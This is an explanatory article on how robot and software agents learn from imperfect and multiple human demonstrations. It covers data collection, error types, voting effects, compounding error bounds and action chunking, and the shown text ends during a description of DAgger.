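# Learning robot and agent policies from imperfect and multiple human demonstrations

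## What demonstrations are and how they fall short

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a robot or software agent learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. Engineers also call it learning from demonstration, or apprenticeship learning. Each recording is a demonstration, and the person who supplies it is a demonstrator, or an operator when they control a robot remotely. The agent learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the learner's task as approximating the policy of one or more "proficient agents", called the expert. But the people who fold shirts or edit spreadsheets for a training set drop things, differ in ability and habit, and do not always want the same result.

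Machines have learned from human demonstrations since at least the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a small neural network, learned to steer a van from examples of human driving. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal that would explain observed behaviour. Pieter Abbeel and Ng used this approach to train agents in 2004.

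Researchers keep using human demonstrations because trial and error from scratch often fails. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot had to hammer a nail. When the researchers rewarded only complete success, the robot never learned. With hand-designed partial credit, it took 50 hours of training and learned an awkward technique. With 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours and hammered better.

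### One task in symbols

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares training methods on simulated tasks, including one where a robot arm has to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod.

The state sₜ describes where the arm, the gripper and the nut are at time t. A robot rarely has access to the full state, so it relies on an observation, which in this task consists of the gripper's position and finger opening plus images from an external camera and a wrist camera. In an easier version of the task, the robot receives the nut's exact position instead of the images. The action aₜ is the next command to the arm, such as to move slightly left or close the fingers. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and a demonstration is a trajectory that a person produced,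 with observations in place of states. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A rollout is one attempt by the trained policy acting on its own.

A reward function r(s, a) scores states and actions. Mandlekar and colleagues used the plainest kind, which pays 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The return is the total over one attempt:

R(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an attempt stops as soon as the nut is on the rod. With γ = 1, every successful attempt has a return of 1, whether the operator moved smoothly or fumbled three times. With γ = 0.99, finishing at step 150 gives a return of about 0.22, and finishing at step 300 gives about 0.05. A demonstrator's suboptimality is the gap between their return and the best achievable one, so a slow operator who always succeeds is optimal with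 γ = 1 but poor with γ = 0.99. How imperfect a demonstration is therefore depends on the reward function, which nobody has written down in most real projects.

### Copying the actions or inferring the goal

Behavioural cloning treats each moment of a recording as a supervised-learning example, with the observation as the input and the person's action as the correct answer. Given M recorded pairs, training looks for the policy parameters θ that maximise Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ), the log-probability that the policy assigns to what the person did. In the robot version described by Construction Physics, a newsletter on engineering and industry, the model receives camera images and the robot's state and predicts the next joint angles, and training reduces the difference between the predicted angles and the real ones. The method is easy to start with because it needs no reward function and no practice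 on the robot. But the objective does not measure whether the task succeeds, so a policy that reproduces a missed grasp scores as well as one that reproduces a good grasp, and a policy gets no credit for outperforming the demonstrator. Small departures from the recordings can also lead the robot into situations that no demonstrator visited.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish cloning, which learns how the expert acts, from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer why. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour, then trains a policy to collect as much of that reward as it can. If the search correctly identifies the goal as "nut on rod", the robot can drop the operator's fumbles, cope when someone moves the rod, and perhaps outdo the operator. However, the method relies on an assumption about how people's actions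 relate to their goals. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, which holds that people choose better options more often but not always. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred goal can be wrong too. Training the policy usually also requires a simulator or a robot to practise on.

### How people record demonstrations in 2026

Teleoperation, or remote control of the robot, gives the most directly usable record because the robot that will run the policy performs the motions itself. Commonly, the operator moves a "leader" arm and the robot's "follower" arm copies it. The dataset behind *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) records 30 frames a second, each containing images from head and wrist cameras, the joint states of both arms, the speed of the mobile base, and a target action from the leader arm's joints. Of its 250 demonstrations, 200 are ordinary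 runs of about a minute and a half. In the other 50, a policy trained on the first 200 controlled the robot and an operator took over to correct it. Robot hands with many joints need a different interface. Operators for *BiDex-100* (2026), a set of simulated two-handed tasks, wore an exoskeleton-style glove that tracked finger joints and a headset that tracked their wrists and hands.

*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) releases ABC-130K, the largest open collection of this kind, with 134,806 episodes across 195 tasks, totalling 3,553 hours. Each episode has an anonymised operator ID, so researchers can compare operators as well as tasks.

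Teleoperation requires a robot and a person at the same time. *AoE* (2026) puts the equipment cost at more than $50,000 per participant, compared with more than $2,000 for wearables such as motion-capture gloves and $300 to $800 for a handheld gripper with a camera, which lets a person do the task directly with a robot-like tool. The teleoperation figure assumes industrial arms, but Allshire and colleagues used arms they describe as low-cost, so the gap can be smaller than these prices suggest.

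Head-camera video is even easier to scale. Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, reported that the data company Micro1 receives more than 160,000 hours a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries, or about 45 times as many hours as all of ABC-130K. The hours are not comparable, because a video of someone washing up contains no robot commands, so a person or a model must work out the hand movements and translate them for a robot's body. The founder of another firm, Objectways, told Yang that only about half the footage his contractors submit is usable. Demonstrators may not know that they are demonstrating. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), a packer at an Indian textile factory is wearing a GoPro for the third time when the reporter explains its purpose.

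Software agents learn from recorded computer use. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, built a tool that runs in the background and captures screen video, mouse and keyboard. A typical task produces thousands of low-level events, which their software merges into clicks, drags and typed strings, an average of 18.6 steps over 22,625 tasks. For each step, the observation is a screenshot from before the mouse began to move, because at the moment of the click the cursor is already on the button and would reveal the correct action. *CUA-Suite* (2026) instead keeps the continuous video, about 55 hours across 87 applications, with every click and keystroke logged to the millisecond. Where no log exists, a model can try to reconstruct one, as *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) does for 39,000 tutorial videos.

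Employers have a ready supply of such data. According to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*, Meta installed software that recorded its US staff's mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots to build agents that can handle things like dropdown menus. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the company suspended the programme after workers protested and a leak exposed collected data within the company.

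Researchers record many people to get variety as well as volume. A policy trained only on one person's demonstrations in one kitchen may depend on that person's habits and that kitchen. *RoboDojo* (2026), a robot benchmark, splits the 100 demonstrations of each task among four operators to widen the range of behaviour and reduce bias towards any one of them. Micro1's head of robotics data similarly told Yang that homes, shops, warehouses and hospitals each need their own recordings because the movements differ. A dataset recorded by many people also contains demonstrations that fall short in different ways.

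### Six kinds of fault

A long, untidy recording can have several causes, and the cure for one may do harm if the cause is another.

Random slips are the simplest flaw in demonstrations. For example, an operator closes the gripper beside the nut, opens it and tries again. Mandlekar and colleagues list missed grasps and noisy movement among the ways in which human data vary. Different people's slips are largely unrelated, so more data dilutes them, and an editor can remove them step by step. Wang and colleagues do roughly this for computer use. They stopped asking annotators for perfect recordings and had a language model compare the screenshots before and after each action. Training skips the steps that the model judges wrong or redundant, but the mistakes stay in the agent's history so that it can learn to notice and correct its own.

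Systematic errors do not average out across demonstrators. Many drivers follow the car in front too closely to stop safely. A policy trained on ten thousand of them will learn the same gap, and adding more drivers only reinforces it. Inspection may also miss such errors. *RoboDojo* checked every trajectory by hand for task completion and quality, which is sensible, but a bad habit would pass if it completed the task and looked ordinary to the inspector. Correcting these errors requires information from outside the recordings, such as measured stopping distances or an explicit model of the bias.

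Skill varies between people and within one person over time. Allshire and colleagues report that one of their shirt-folders averaged 59 seconds an episode, while another averaged 205 seconds and left worse folds. For their shirt-folding experiments, they kept only the later half of each operator's episodes because people tended to improve with practice. The natural remedy is to select or weight demonstrations by who made them and when, though how much skill affects the finished policy is an empirical question.

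Demonstrators also differ in method, which is a problem with the dataset rather than with any one person's demonstrations. One operator grips the nut from the left and another from the right, and both get it onto the rod. Neither recording needs correcting, and discarding one wastes good data. But a policy that blends the two reaches for a point in between that neither operator used. The policy has to represent both methods and commit to one.

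Differences in aim can look much the same on video. The closest case in the reporting on data collection is in the Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026). Instawork, a staffing firm, orders scripted movements, while Sunain, a data-capture startup, asks for natural behaviour, including breaking off from cooking to close a tap left running in the bathroom. If the two sets of footage were combined, the same situation, a pan on the stove and a tap running, could call for opposite actions, each correct under its own instructions. No single reward function fits both, and averaging the two would satisfy neither set of instructions. Someone has to decide whose aim the robot should adopt, or give it a way to tell which one applies.

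One can often only guess whether two demonstrators differ in aim or in skill. If operator 1 had been slow and neat, she might have cared more about neatness, but she was slow and less neat, so lower skill is the simpler explanation. However, Allshire and colleagues also found signs that the two operators differed in how strict they were before moving to the next stage of a fold, which is partly a difference in aim.

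Finally, the equipment limits the quality of demonstrations regardless of the demonstrator's ability or intentions. Construction Physics notes that teleoperators often cannot feel what the robot is touching and that the controls are clumsy, so a dexterous person can produce a poor recording of a delicate task. Better controls would help with this, but more effort from the operator probably would not. Cameras also lose information. One couple working for Sunain had a cooking video rejected because steam blocked the view.

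A subtler problem arises when the person knows something that is missing from the policy's observation. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people act on what they did earlier as well as on what they currently see. In shirt folding, for example, a finished fold and a crumpled shirt can look alike to the camera, depending on the light and the cloth. The person remembers folding the shirt, but a policy that sees only the current image has no record of it. Allshire and colleagues started ten trials with a half-folded shirt. In five of them the policy flattened the shirt out again, and in four of those five it grabbed one that it had already folded or put away. The behaviour disappeared when a separate classifier told the policy which subtask it was on, although one trial still ran out of time after a missed grasp.

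## Which human mistakes a copying policy keeps

Suppose fifty people demonstrate the nut task, and some of them close the gripper too early. A plain recording doesn't mark that action as a mistake. Whether the trained robot repeats it depends on how many people did it, whether they did it in the same situations, and how the robot picks an action from its learned probabilities.

### The policy that log loss converges to

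One can work out what behavioural cloning learns one state at a time. Let q(a|s) be the fraction of recorded moments in state s at which the person took action a. The average loss in that state is

−Σₐ q(a|s) log π(a|s) = H(q) + KL(q‖π)

The entropy H(q) measures how much the recorded actions vary, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖π) measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the recorded fractions. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the policy takes each action as often as people did. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) gives the general version, in which cloning minimises the divergence from the demonstrator's policy over the states the demonstrator visits. For a finite set of states, *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives the solution as the number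 of times people took action a in state s divided by the number of times they were in s.

If several people supplied the data, each with their own policy πᵢ, the recorded fractions are a weighted average of what those people do:

π(a|s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) πᵢ(a|s), where wᵢ(s) = nᵢ(s) / Σⱼ nⱼ(s)

Here nᵢ(s) is the number of recorded moments from demonstrator i in state s. The result assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to represent any set of probabilities. A model that outputs one continuous action and trains on squared error will average the actions instead. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) points out that cloning fits a single policy to everyone, which can match each person exactly only if they all behave identically.

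*Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) notes that the standard objective weighs every state-action pair equally. A slow demonstrator therefore has more influence on the policy than a fast one who records the same number of episodes. In that case, the slower of Allshire and colleagues' two shirt-folders would supply about 3.5 times as many frames as the faster one. Repeated mistakes within a demonstration also gain weight. An operator who misses the nut three times before grasping it adds three wrong actions and one right one to what may be nearly the same state, so three quarters of her data at that point is wrong even though her demonstration succeeded.

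All of this applies beyond robots. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that autoregressive language models are trained with the same log loss, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

### Independent slips and shared errors

A trained policy gives probabilities, and something still has to pick an action. The robot can sample from the probabilities as they are, or it can sharpen them with a temperature τ:

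π_τ(a|s) = π(a|s)^(1/τ) / Σ_b π(b|s)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1, this is ordinary sampling. In the limit as τ approaches zero, the policy always takes the most common action. The table shows how often the policy acts correctly in three made-up states.

| What the recordings contain | Sampling, τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | Commonest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% right, 20% one mistake | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 30% right, 70% spread evenly over seven mistakes | 30% | 56% | 100% |
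| 40% right, 60% the same wrong shortcut | 40% | 31% | 0% |

People err more often in the middle row than in the bottom row, but a low temperature fully corrects the middle row and makes the bottom row worse. The effect depends on whether any single mistake is more common than the right action. Independent mistakes tend to be spread across different actions, so they cancel out. A shared error, such as drivers following too closely, is concentrated on one action, and if 60% of people make it, a policy that always takes the most common action will make it every time. This comparison has to be made separately for each state, because a dataset that is 80% right overall can still contain a few states where most people go wrong, and the policy will fail in those states.

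A policy that takes the most common action in the recordings is in effect holding a vote among them, so results about voting apply. *Odds Law* (2026) considers voters who share a cause of error, where p(S) is the chance that a voter is right in circumstances S that affect everybody. It proves that as the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong tends to the probability that p(S) is below one half. More demonstrators therefore help only where most people get it right. Even there, correlated errors reduce the benefit. If any two demonstrators' errors have correlation γ, then n demonstrators are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. With γ = 0.1, a hundred demonstrators are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above ten.

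Some of the clearest measurements of how often errors coincide come from language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. I would be wary of applying the 87% figure to robot operators.

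But operators who learned from the same trainer, or who see the nut from the same misleading camera angle, could easily make the same mistakes.

### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to test whether a copying policy can beat everyone it copied. They started with about a billion human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023, and trained small language models of 50 million parameters to continue the written record of a game. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The models received the moves and results, but no ratings, board positions or rules. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish to get a rating on the Lichess scale.

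At a temperature of 1, no model beat the best players in its data. At 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most likely move, the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating between 1,450 and 1,500, and the model with a 1,300 limit reached about 1,500. The model with a 1,500 limit did not exceed that rating at any temperature.

The gains came mostly from a small number of positions. The low temperature raised the 1,000 model's chance of winning, by Stockfish's estimate, by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. That fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players make different blunders. Low-temperature play was still far from perfect. The model chose the move Stockfish rated best 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% with ordinary sampling.

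The 1,500 model may have failed to improve because its players made similar mistakes. The theory requires demonstrators whose errors differ, for example because each plays well in some positions and randomly in others. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied people's moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times, and found that variety fell as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2,000-rated one. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. The measure also counts varied good moves along with varied blunders, so it does not directly show that stronger players share their mistakes.

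Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, controlled the errors directly. They invented facts about fictional people and places, gave each simulated expert true versions of some facts and randomly corrupted versions of the rest, and trained a language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of queries correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's. This is the middle row of the table, in which the wrong answers scatter and the right one is the most common even though fewer than half the experts give it. But the experiment made the errors independent by design, so it doesn't show how independent real people's errors are.

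There is also a way to beat the demonstrators without lowering the temperature. If every demonstrator has the same weight in every state, the sampled policy's expected reward is just the average of theirs, and an average cannot exceed the best of them. Abreu and colleagues drop the assumption of equal weights. For two demonstrators a and b, they show that the sampled policy can beat both only if

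E_s[(r_a(s) − r_b(s)) (w_a(s) − w_b(s))] > 0

where rᵢ(s) is demonstrator i's expected reward in state s. In other words, people have to supply more of the data where they are better. Suppose one operator grasps correctly 90% of the time but places correctly only 50% of the time, and another is the reverse. Each averages 70% over the two stages, and so does an equal mixture. If each supplies 90% of the data for their stronger stage, the mixture is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time in both. *RoboDojo*'s even split of each task among four operators largely gives up this advantage.

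Abreu and colleagues present specialisation as the answer to misconceptions that most non-experts share. Their models approached perfect accuracy when there were enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew. However, their description suggests that each expert's wrong facts were still random. If so, the experiment shows that specialisation helps, but not that it can overcome a popular misconception.

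### Copied bugs and stray clicks

Software projects are convenient for studying copied mistakes because their histories contain both the faulty line and the later fix. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 bugs from open-source Java projects and gave seven language models the code that came before each faulty line. They compared the next line each model wrote with the original bug and the fix. GPT-4o reproduced the fix exactly in 151 cases and the bug exactly in 152. Across the seven models, about 40% of the completions classed as buggy were exact copies of the historical bug, ranging from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o.

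The mixture result may explain this. A model trained on the file both before and after the repair has two demonstrators for the same state, and the log loss does not favour the later one. The researchers also tried generating several completions and keeping the one most similar to the rest. This and two other selection methods made the output more consistent but did not significantly reduce the error rate, as one would expect if a model's samples share the same error.

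Guo and colleagues compared text instead of running the code, so a correct line with unusual wording could have been marked wrong. Bugs also tend to occur in difficult code, which would lower accuracy even without copying. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current coding agents, many of which are also trained by reinforcement learning on whether their code works.

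The weights wᵢ(s) depend on the state, which for a language model includes everything already in the file. Careless authors write a larger share of the text that follows careless code, so a sloppy file shifts the weights towards them. A model that copies well should then continue the file sloppily, even if it would have written clean code in a clean file.

Computer-use agents can inherit mistakes from other agents as well as from people. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) had an OpenAI agent attempt 1,326 web tasks 16 times each and kept the 13,338 attempts that a grading model judged successful. Another model then scored the individual steps in those attempts, and fewer than half passed. A student model trained on all 97,000 steps in one such set completed 29.9% of test tasks on average. Training that targeted only the 46,000 steps that passed raised the average to 39.6%.

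That is fairly strong evidence that copied mistakes lower performance, although the grader also marked down steps that were only inefficient. The effect was smaller on another benchmark, Mind2Web-Live, where removing the bad steps raised a 7-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success only from 15% to 17%. *EvoCUA* (2026) reports that agents trained on successful attempts with redundant steps left in gave conflicting actions for the same state or clicked the same spot endlessly.

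Using one model as the teacher makes shared errors more likely. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tests language models that must interpret their teammates, finds that copies of one model fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Most of this excess comes from cases that are hard for every model, which alone predict joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. Mixing different models removed the excess specific to each model but not the excess due to hard cases. By the same logic, sixteen attempts by one agent provide much less information about what to click than sixteen independent opinions would.

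### When a recorded mistake is worth keeping

Some researchers argue for keeping mistakes in the data because people also show how to fix them. Wang and colleagues stopped asking for flawless recordings for this reason. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, similarly argues that failed installations and dead ends show recovery more directly than the final successful command does, and that keeping only successful attempts can remove these examples.

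The argument is sound within limits. Suppose operators miss 20% of their grasps, then open the gripper and try again. A policy that samples its actions will copy both the misses and the recoveries. Even without labels, a policy that always takes the most common action will grasp correctly, and if something else makes it miss, it will open the gripper, because that is what people did after a miss.

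This fails when the mistake is the most common action. If most operators miss on their first try, the robot misses, opens the gripper, returns to a state that looks like the one it started from, and misses again. As with the half-folded shirts, a policy that sees only the current image has no memory of the first miss, so it may keep repeating the mistake.

So the recording has to run continuously from the mistake to the repair and mark which steps were wrong. Training can then keep those steps in the history without teaching the policy to copy them, as Wang and colleagues do. *VeriGraph* (2026) does the same for data-analysis agents, accepting examples with mistakes in earlier turns if the step to copy is correct. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) also selects individual steps from failed attempts, which can contain correct actions and useful reflections. The instruction has to be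 accurate as well. Annotators for *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) could rewrite a task description to match what they had done, which can turn a mistake under one instruction into a correct demonstration of another.

The policy also needs to detect that something went wrong, which is hard. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failed attempts by six computer-use agents. In 78.1% of the annotated errors, the problem became visible only three or more steps after its cause, and the median delay was 17 steps. Wang and colleagues' agents receive three screenshots by default, plus a text record of earlier actions. If that text omits the evidence of a mistake, the agent cannot connect the mistake with its repair.

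Human demonstrations may also show recoveries from different mistakes than the ones agents make. Hu and colleagues found that execution errors, such as invalid clicks, account for 84.3% of the root causes in Wang and colleagues' human recordings. Planning and perception errors, such as choosing records from the wrong year, account for 57.3% of the agents' own failures. Watching someone correct an invalid click teaches an agent little about noticing that it has chosen the wrong year's records.

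Hu and colleagues therefore built training examples from agents' own failures. They had a model continue from the erroneous state with hints about what had gone wrong, kept the continuation only if an automatic check confirmed that it completed the task, and then removed the hints. After training on about 8,600 of these examples, a model detected inherited errors 35.2% of the time, up from 19.9%. On tasks that began without inherited errors, its success rate within three attempts also rose, from 9.2% to 24.5% on the MyPCBench benchmark and from 24.1% to 34.9% on the Odysseys benchmark. The training tasks were built from MyPCBench tasks, so familiarity could explain part of the larger gain there. Some of the improvement may also come from extra practice at long tasks rather than from the recoveries.

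## How small errors grow during a task

A policy that copies demonstrations can fail even when the demonstrators made no mistakes. Suppose every operator carries the nut straight to the rod, but the trained robot drifts a centimetre to the left on the way. No operator was in that position, so the recordings contain no example of how to get back. The robot's next action may take it further off course, and the camera image then looks even less like the training data. Distribution shift is the mismatch between the recorded situations and the ones the policy reaches by itself, and compounding error is the resulting growth in mistakes.

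### From a 0.1% error rate to a failed task

Let ε be the chance that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. The task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the robot is making no progress. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost, π is the learned policy and π* is the demonstrator's. Until its first mistake, the policy stays in states that the demonstrator visits, so the chance of a mistake somewhere in T steps is at most εT. After that, the recordings give no information about what the policy will do. In the worst case it pays the full cost on every remaining step, which is at most T. Multiplying the two gives εT².

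With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound on the extra loss is 10. At that error rate, about 9.5% of attempts contain a mistake, and if each mistake ruins the rest of the attempt, the average loss is about 4.9 steps. The bound is roughly twice as high because it treats every mistake as if it came on the first step. Doubling the task length raises the bound to 40.

The outlook improves if the policy has a low error rate on the states that it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove that in this case

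J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uεT

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. To see why, imagine that the learner controls the first few steps and the demonstrator controls the rest. Giving the learner one more step adds at most u times the chance that it errs on that step, and there are T steps to hand over.

With u = 1, the same numbers give 0.1 instead of 10. But u = 1 means that a mistake wastes one step and the demonstrator can then carry on as before. If picking up a dropped nut takes 20 steps, the bound is 2. If the nut rolls off the table, u may be close to 100 and the bound close to 10. The comparison also assumes the same ε in both cases, although a clumsy learner gets into a wider range of states than a demonstrator, and acting correctly in all of them may be harder.

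### Discrete choices and continuous movements

The quadratic bound seems to imply that cloning needs far more data for long tasks. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this is often too pessimistic for policies trained with log loss. Earlier analyses bounded the error at a typical step and then multiplied by T. Foster and his co-authors directly bound the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator at any point in an attempt. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

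J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here J is expected reward instead of cost, R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. T does not appear in the bound, but it can affect R. In the nut task, which gives reward only for success, R is 1 however long the task takes. If the robot earns reward at every step, R and the bound grow linearly with T.

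This result holds only if the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own policy and reuse the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, log|Π| grows with T and the bound depends on task length again. The result also depends on how consistent the demonstrator is. If the demonstrator's actions vary, the main term in the bound shrinks as 1/√n, so doubling the data cuts it by about 29% instead of half. Pooling data from fifty operators with different habits has the same effect as using one very inconsistent demonstrator.

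The guarantee also counts two actions as different unless they are identical. This works for chess moves and words, but a robot's commands are continuous. If the operator would have moved the arm 10 millimetres and the policy moves it 10.01, that counts as an error, and the policy will probably make one like it on every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that deterministic policies with continuous actions cannot achieve the kind of closeness Foster and his co-authors require.

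The small differences matter if they grow. A 1-millimetre error that grows by 5% a step reaches about 13 centimetres after 100 steps, while one that shrinks by 5% a step almost disappears. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially even when disturbances to the system die out by themselves and the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic. For some such systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator has a larger error when it executes the task than on the demonstrator's states, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

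The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps their own world stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would be a poor imitation. Whatever smooth policy the learner chooses, small errors grow in at least one of the worlds. The result applies to behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and offline reinforcement learning, as long as the learner gets no further practice.

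So the results are compatible. The quadratic bound assumes a given error rate and the worst possible outcome after a mistake. The log-loss bound applies when the policy can match the demonstrator's actions exactly most of the time, and the exponential result applies when it can only get close. The exponential result also describes the worst case. When Foster and his co-authors tested a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, the gap between its performance and its teacher's did not grow as the task got longer. However, the teacher was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which is probably more consistent than a group of people.

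Simchowitz and colleagues also find that exponential error growth can be avoided if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, or if the policy is more complicated, for example one that commits to several actions at once. But if the system itself is unstable, meaning that disturbances grow unless corrected, no method that learns only from ordinary recordings can rule out exponential growth.

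### Predicting several actions at once

Most modern robot policies use action chunking. From one observation oₜ, the policy predicts the next k actions, and training maximises

Σₜ log π(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | oₜ)

The robot carries out some or all of these actions before it uses a new observation. Some systems predict a new chunk at every step and combine the overlapping predictions, which is called temporal ensembling. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) gives the executed action as a weighted average, Σᵢ wᵢ aₜ|ₜ₋ᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where aₜ|ₜ₋ᵢ is the action for time t that the policy predicted i steps earlier.

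Executing actions in chunks helps, which is surprising because a robot that takes several steps without using new camera images cannot react to changes during those steps. The usual explanations are that chunks capture the smooth, connected way people move, that they leave fewer decisions to get wrong, and that predicting further ahead teaches the model more about the task.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on stability. A learned policy that reacts at every step can amplify its own errors. If the system damps disturbances by itself, carrying out a long enough chunk of actions gives it time to do so before the policy reacts again. They prove that the error over the whole task then stays within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrator's states,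 however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants.

For action chunking to limit error growth, the robot has to carry out the chunk of actions it predicts. In a simulated task where an arm hangs up a tool, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised success, while predicting a long chunk and using only its first action did not bring the same benefit. Their demonstrator was a deterministic policy and the learner saw the full state, so chunking can help even without human quirks or missing information. The arm also had a low-level controller that steered it towards each commanded position, which made the system stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with no such controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

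In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested the common explanations for chunking's gains on Libero-90, which has 90 simulated tasks with 50 successful human demonstrations each. They compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses one action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. On average, the delayed policy did as well as chunking or better. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy and does not plan them jointly, so neither fewer decisions nor smoother sequences can explain the gains on these tasks.

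Part of the answer may be that people do not react instantly. The camera image from ten steps earlier predicted the operators' actions best. If people responded only to the current scene, and the camera captured all of it, an older image could not be more informative than the latest one. Lazzati and colleagues also found that chunking acts like an ensemble, because a policy that predicts twenty actions at once learns to act on observations of twenty different ages. Running a chunked policy with a randomly chosen delay at each step matched ordinary chunking in all of their simulated and real-world settings.

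Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, examined the stability explanation directly. He added a small error to one action, measured the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed attempts, and fitted a growth rate λ to

log(gap after j steps) ≈ α + λj

A negative λ means that the error shrinks. Across twelve simulated tasks, states where the error clearly shrank were rare. On recorded human demonstrations of the square-nut task, the median λ was 0.017 per step, which would enlarge an error by about half over the 24 steps measured. Letting the policy react at every step rarely made a growing error clearly shrink.

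These measurements make it doubtful that stability explains most of the benefit of chunking, but they do not refute the theorem. In most states the growth rate was too small or too uncertain to classify. The theorem's definition of stability also allows an error to grow before it dies away, and Goyal found that the growth came mostly in the early steps. On present evidence, I would give more weight to delays and the committee effect as explanations for ordinary arm tasks, and treat stability as a condition for using long chunks safely.

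### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the missing examples. Ross and colleagues introduced it as a loop:

1. A demonstrator performs the task, and the first policy learns from the recordings.
2. The policy attempts the task, and the system stores every state that it reaches.
3. The demonstrator gives the action that they would have taken in each of those states.
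4. These examples join all the earlier data, and a new policy trains on the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, the engineers keep the policy that does best on validation data.

The demonstrator can share control during step 2. At round i, the demonstrator's policy chooses each action with probability βᵢ, and the learner's policy chooses it otherwise. This stops a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that a better one would never reach. In theory, the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

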